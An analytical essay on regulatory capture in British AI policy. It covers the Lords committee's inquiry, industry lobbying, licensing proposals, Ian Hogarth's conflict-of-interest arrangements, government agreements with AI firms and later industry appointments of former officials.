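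The Government had also changed how it took outside advice. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said the AI Council's quarterly meetings had slowed the department down. Ministers now consulted a pool of experts, individually or together, when they needed to. This was faster, but it let officials choose whom to call and what to ask, and it lacked the regular meetings at which members of a standing council can raise unwelcome subjects.

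The evidence of lobbying's effects was better in Brussels. In June 2023 Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had asked EU officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, while Sam Altman was publicly calling for regulation. The text that the European Parliament approved was close to what OpenAI had requested. That autumn the French government opposed binding rules for such models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who now advised Mistral AI and owned shares in it, was also arguing for lighter rules. The final Act nevertheless placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, so the companies did not get everything they wanted. France may also have wanted to protect a promising national company even without being lobbied by it.

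For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues have since interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about methods of regulatory capture. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine control of information. The interviews record what informed people believed and cannot measure how often each method worked.

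The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that emphasised some goals at the expense of others, whereas the Lords committee had mostly discussed rules strict enough to shut out new companies. A government worried only about excessive regulation could overlook a company using its influence to prevent regulation altogether.

Some investors read the finding in this one-sided way. Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain*, by a venture capitalist who had given evidence to the inquiry, said the committee had told the Government to reject "the safety panic" and regulatory capture, but the committee had also asked for mandatory safety tests.

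### Who would gain from licences

Microsoft's proposal to license highly capable models and the computing centres behind them is the best test of the charge, because critics of capture had this kind of rule in mind. Microsoft would also have had to pay for tests and accept inspection, but it already had lawyers, security staff and a relationship with the regulators, and it ran many of the computing centres. A start-up would have had to fund an application before it had anything to sell. Developers that publish their weights would have lost the most, because the plan's security rules could have stopped them from publishing.

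Not all large companies stood to gain from licensing. Meta could have afforded a licence but opposed the plan, partly because it released its models openly. The public would have gained if a licensing authority had stopped a dangerous release, and hospitals or banks might have been more willing to buy a model that had passed an official test.

The economist Bruce Yandle described this kind of alliance in 1983, using the example of American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because legal shops had to close. The fact that bootleggers profited is not enough to show whether the laws were good. Similarly, Microsoft's commercial interest was a reason to examine its proposal carefully, but the proposal still had to be judged on its merits.

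A rule can favour large firms and still be justified. Clinical trials are expensive, which favours large drug companies, but few people would let a small company sell an untested medicine. *RFI Response.Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025), a submission to the US Government, acknowledges that rules may address "legitimate concerns" yet have unintended effects on competition, because established firms can more easily afford to comply. It recommends research into how proposed rules would affect start-ups compared with established companies, and piloting rules before applying them more widely.

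The case for licences therefore depends on how much harm they would prevent and whether a less burdensome rule would prevent as much. Microsoft partly addressed the burden by limiting its plan to models more capable than any on sale in 2023. The Government could have reduced it further for small companies by paying for their tests, publishing the test methods in advance and setting a deadline for each decision. Such changes would have lowered the barrier to entry and kept the safety benefit. The charge of capture would have been stronger if Microsoft had resisted them, but no committee member asked its witness about them.

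OpenAI's later conduct also counts against the simplest version of the charge. Critics said that Altman proposed licences in 2023 to keep competitors out, but by 2025 he had turned against the idea, which Britain never adopted. If licences had been such a valuable barrier, OpenAI would have had good reason to keep asking for them. It may have meant the original proposal sincerely, or it may have decided that weak regulation would suit it better.

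### The Hogarth case

The committee closely examined one possible conflict of interest. In June 2023 the Government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and partner in the investment firm Plural, as chair of its AI taskforce, an unpaid post that he combined with his business career. At the first hearing he said that he and Sarah Munby, the department's permanent secretary, had gone through all his investments and agreed which ones he would sell. He called it "a reasonably expensive thing to do". Baroness Stowell said that publishing the details would protect him as much as anyone. Hogarth welcomed the scrutiny, but said the commercial interests involved were a reason to delay publication until the sales were complete.

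Stowell wrote to Munby, the most senior official in Donelan's department, on 22 September. Munby replied on 19 October that she had reviewed Hogarth's direct and indirect holdings in detail. She and Hogarth had signed a statement of the measures, which varied with the type of business and holding. She would not publish it because it was commercially sensitive, but she offered to meet Stowell. The committee discussed the matter with Munby in private, and Stowell wrote again on 30 November to press for more openness.

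In its report the committee said it was reassured by how seriously the Government took such conflicts. It said there was "no suggestion of a link" between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and the later changes in Government policy. But it complained that the public did not know enough about the types of measures involved, and that the Government had set no deadline for confirming that they were complete.

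*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) lists four investments that fell directly within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, Stability AI, and two smaller AI safety and security companies, Conjecture and Lakera. Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He kept a shareholding in Stability AI but arranged to receive no personal financial gain from it. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company that the department had considered outside the taskforce's scope.

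The department required him to sell the shares at the value they had when he became chair in June 2023, so he could not profit from any rise that his work for the Government might have caused. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, to keep confidential information from his outside businesses, and to take no part in Plural's decisions to buy or sell shares in companies directly within the institute's scope.

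These were strong protections. Standing aside from particular decisions would not have been enough, because the head of a body that tests AI models can affect the value of the whole industry. Hogarth's original holdings also make a simple theory of self-interest unlikely, since greater government concern about safety might have helped Conjecture and Lakera, while restrictions on open models could have hurt Stability AI. The remaining problem was one of appearance. Ben Brooks of Stability AI gave evidence alongside Hogarth in September 2023 and welcomed his appointment, when the public had no list of Hogarth's investments. There is no sign that this was improper, but a published list would have let people judge for themselves.

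### Civil society and the inquiry's own witnesses

Groupthink can also affect a parliamentary inquiry, and some campaigners thought this one heard too much from business. An organisation that had submitted evidence issued a statement on the day of a hearing in November 2023. *AI for Public and Planetary Benefit* called it "deeply disappointing" that civil society had so little representation, and said that MPs and peers should consult AI companies but also counter their influence on policy. It listed people with experience of AI's effects on immigration decisions, welfare claims and workers' rights, whom a committee looking for experts on language models might overlook.

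The criticism was fair for that day's balance of witnesses but less fair for the inquiry as a whole. The committee took evidence from the Ada Lovelace Institute, Rachel Coldicutt of Careful Industries and the campaign group Connected by Data, and quoted several of their criticisms. It also heard from authors and publishers, who also had a commercial interest but disagreed strongly with the developers. It held roundtables, hosted by the software company Intuit, to hear from small and medium-sized businesses.

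Baroness Harding had made a similar complaint about the Government at the first hearing. She told Hogarth that his advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from "civic society". He replied that he had been in the job for only 11 weeks and would add more members. He pointed to Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising family doctor on the board, who could speak about patients who had diagnosed themselves with ChatGPT. Harding accepted that he had had little time, but urged him to think about social problems beyond national security.

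### The remedies and the Government's replies

The committee encouraged closer links between officials and the industry, but recommended stronger checks on how departments used the industry's advice. One check was red teaming, in which people inside or outside government look for flaws in a draft policy decision before ministers adopt it. They might ask who would profit from a proposed test, whether the evidence for it came from one company, and what a small developer would have to do to pass. The Ministry of Defence already used such methods.

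| Recommendation | Government's position in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy | Competition was already a core aim of its plan for digital regulation |
| Measure how new policies and standards affect competition | It would consider the effect on competition before legislating |
| Have people red-team and criticise draft policies | No commitment |
| Train officials in the technology | It had recruited specialists to the AI Safety Institute |
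| Publish proposed standards and benchmarks for consultation | No specific commitment |
| For senior AI posts, describe the measures against conflicts and confirm them publicly within six months | Staff in the institute's research unit had to declare conflicts; the department later published some senior figures' interests |

The committee's proposal on competition closely followed a request from Stability AI, which would have benefited from such a policy. In September 2023 Brooks had asked the Government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective", because the digital economy had ended up with one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud providers. The committee had good independent reasons to adopt the idea, including work by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), and it dropped the emphasis on openness to avoid favouring one side.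 This is a good example of influence without capture, because the company argued in public and the committee changed the company's proposal before accepting it.

On 28 November 2023 Stowell asked Camrose what arrangements his department had for avoiding capture. Camrose said that the Government would not have done a good job if the companies that succeeded in AI were "simply the same companies that succeeded previously". He acknowledged criticism that large companies had dominated the guest list at Bletchley Park, and explained that they were the closest to producing frontier models. He described help for smaller firms, including better skills, access to computing power and greater public trust in AI. These measures could make the market more competitive, but they would not help an official notice that a draft standard favoured a large company. The committee observed that he had not suggested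 stronger governance.

In the Government's response, Donelan answered the recommendations on open models, competition and capture together in three paragraphs. She said a bill then before Parliament would give the CMA the tools to deal with significant competition problems in AI. On capture, she mentioned only the rules on conflicts of interest at the AI Safety Institute. Her covering letter cited praise from Google DeepMind and OpenAI as a sign that the Government's approach was working. This was weak evidence, because a company may praise a policy either for being well designed or for imposing few obligations.

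Stowell wrote back to Donelan on 2 May 2024, the day the Government's response appeared. She said the committee was "disappointed" that ministers had not publicly committed to stronger safeguards against capture, which needed to "go beyond declaring interests". She warned that even an unfounded impression of closeness between policymakers and technology leaders could do lasting damage to public trust. She asked again for a competition objective, and wanted people inside and outside government to examine new policies against it.

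Donelan answered two weeks later that the Government had brought technical expertise in-house "without compromising our impartiality". It had hired researchers and engineers with experience at leading AI companies. She added that the institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation. Her answer dealt well with the shortage of knowledge, since officials who can run a test do not have to accept a company's word for the result. It dealt less well with groupthink, because people from the same few companies may share assumptions about which risks matter and how to measure them. The institute could not make rules, but ministers intended to use its findings when making them.

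The promised competition law also dealt with a different problem, since it allows the CMA to act against a company that already has substantial and entrenched market power. The committee had designed its safeguards for a much earlier stage, when officials choose a threshold or testing method and can create an unfair barrier by doing so.

### The debate of November 2024

Stowell pursued the matter with the new Labour government. She wrote to Munby on 29 October 2024, according to UK Parliament's list of the inquiry's publications. When the Lords debated the report on 21 November, she welcomed the department's publication of the conflicts of interest of key senior figures, which met part of what the committee wanted on disclosure. She said this "sets a really good example to everyone else".

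Stowell was more worried about ministers' attitude to the companies. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had argued that governments should deal with the largest technology firms much as they deal with nation states. She asked for an assurance that ministers meant to "deter bad behaviour by big tech companies, not defer to it". Lord Kamall warned against "regulatory capture or rent seeking", meaning attempts by large companies to profit from rules that impose costs on others. Baroness Wheatcroft said the report's two most important messages were the need to avoid capture and the need to act quickly.

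Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied on competition. The bill had become law in May, and he expected its measures to be in force by January 2025. He did not mention capture or answer the point about deference. He said the planned AI law would apply only to the few companies developing the most advanced models. That would have spared most small firms the cost of compliance, which was the committee's main worry about safety rules. But the Government would also have relied mainly on those few companies for information about what the law should require.

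### Closer ties since 2025

The Government then made agreements with companies it might later have to regulate. It signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July, and announced a partnership with Google DeepMind in December. The agreements covered subjects such as the use of AI in public services, investment, scientific research and cooperation with the AI Security Institute. They were voluntary, gave the companies no formal say over legislation and could bring public benefits, including earlier access to models. But they also meant that ministers were trying to attract a company's investment, use its products and test its models while deciding how strictly to regulate it.

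This dependence may affect policy. Officials have feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if the government created a new regulator. The committee had similarly feared that officials would come to depend on a few companies, though for expertise rather than for access to models. The officials' fear falls short of capture on Carpenter and Moss's test, because no company is publicly known to have threatened to withdraw access in order to stop a law. Ministers also had other reasons not to legislate. They wanted economic growth, and in early 2025 they delayed their AI bill partly to stay close to the Trump administration.

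Both governments had relied on the competition regulator, the CMA, in their answers to the committee, but its record is also mixed. In January 2025 ministers replaced its chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, which critics saw as a concession to large technology companies. In October, however, the CMA used its new powers to give Google "strategic market status" in general search. The designation allows the CMA to impose special rules on Google and covers the AI summaries in Google's search results.

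Several people who had shaped British AI policy later took jobs connected with the industry. Rishi Sunak, who had set up the AI Safety Institute as Prime Minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, on condition that he did not lobby the Government for them for two years after leaving office. Donelan, who had answered the committee on capture, took a post with a consultancy. *Advice letter Michelle Donelan advisor Fullbrook Strategies*, the official assessment of the appointment, notes that she had set the tone for the Government's approach to frontier AI. It found that the consultancy had no relationship with her old department and that none of her decisions had been specific to the firm, though the firm might represent technology companies. Such jobs can give companies useful contacts and may lead serving ministers to think about future employers, but they do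 not show that a minister favoured anyone while in office.

Matt Clifford's case raised a harder problem. Clifford, a technology investor, had helped to organise the Bletchley summit, written the Government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and advised the Prime Minister on AI. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money. His interests had been questioned before. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) covered a freedom of information request about Clifford and another appointee, Saul Klein, whom the requester described as shareholders in Faculty. The department released part of the information requested, having previously said that both men had declared all relevant conflicts.

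In 2026 Anthropic appointed Clifford to a post that he intended to hold while remaining chair of ARIA. Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, called it "a global lobbying role". In a published letter to the AI minister dated 4 September, she said that holding both posts created "a clear conflict of interest", because much of ARIA's research involved AI. She asked how the Government would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two organisations, even by accident, and what assessment it had made before agreeing that he could keep both posts. She also asked whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by standing aside from particular decisions. The Lords committee had recommended that the Government disclose how it managed such conflicts, but had not said when it should refuse to let someone hold both jobs.
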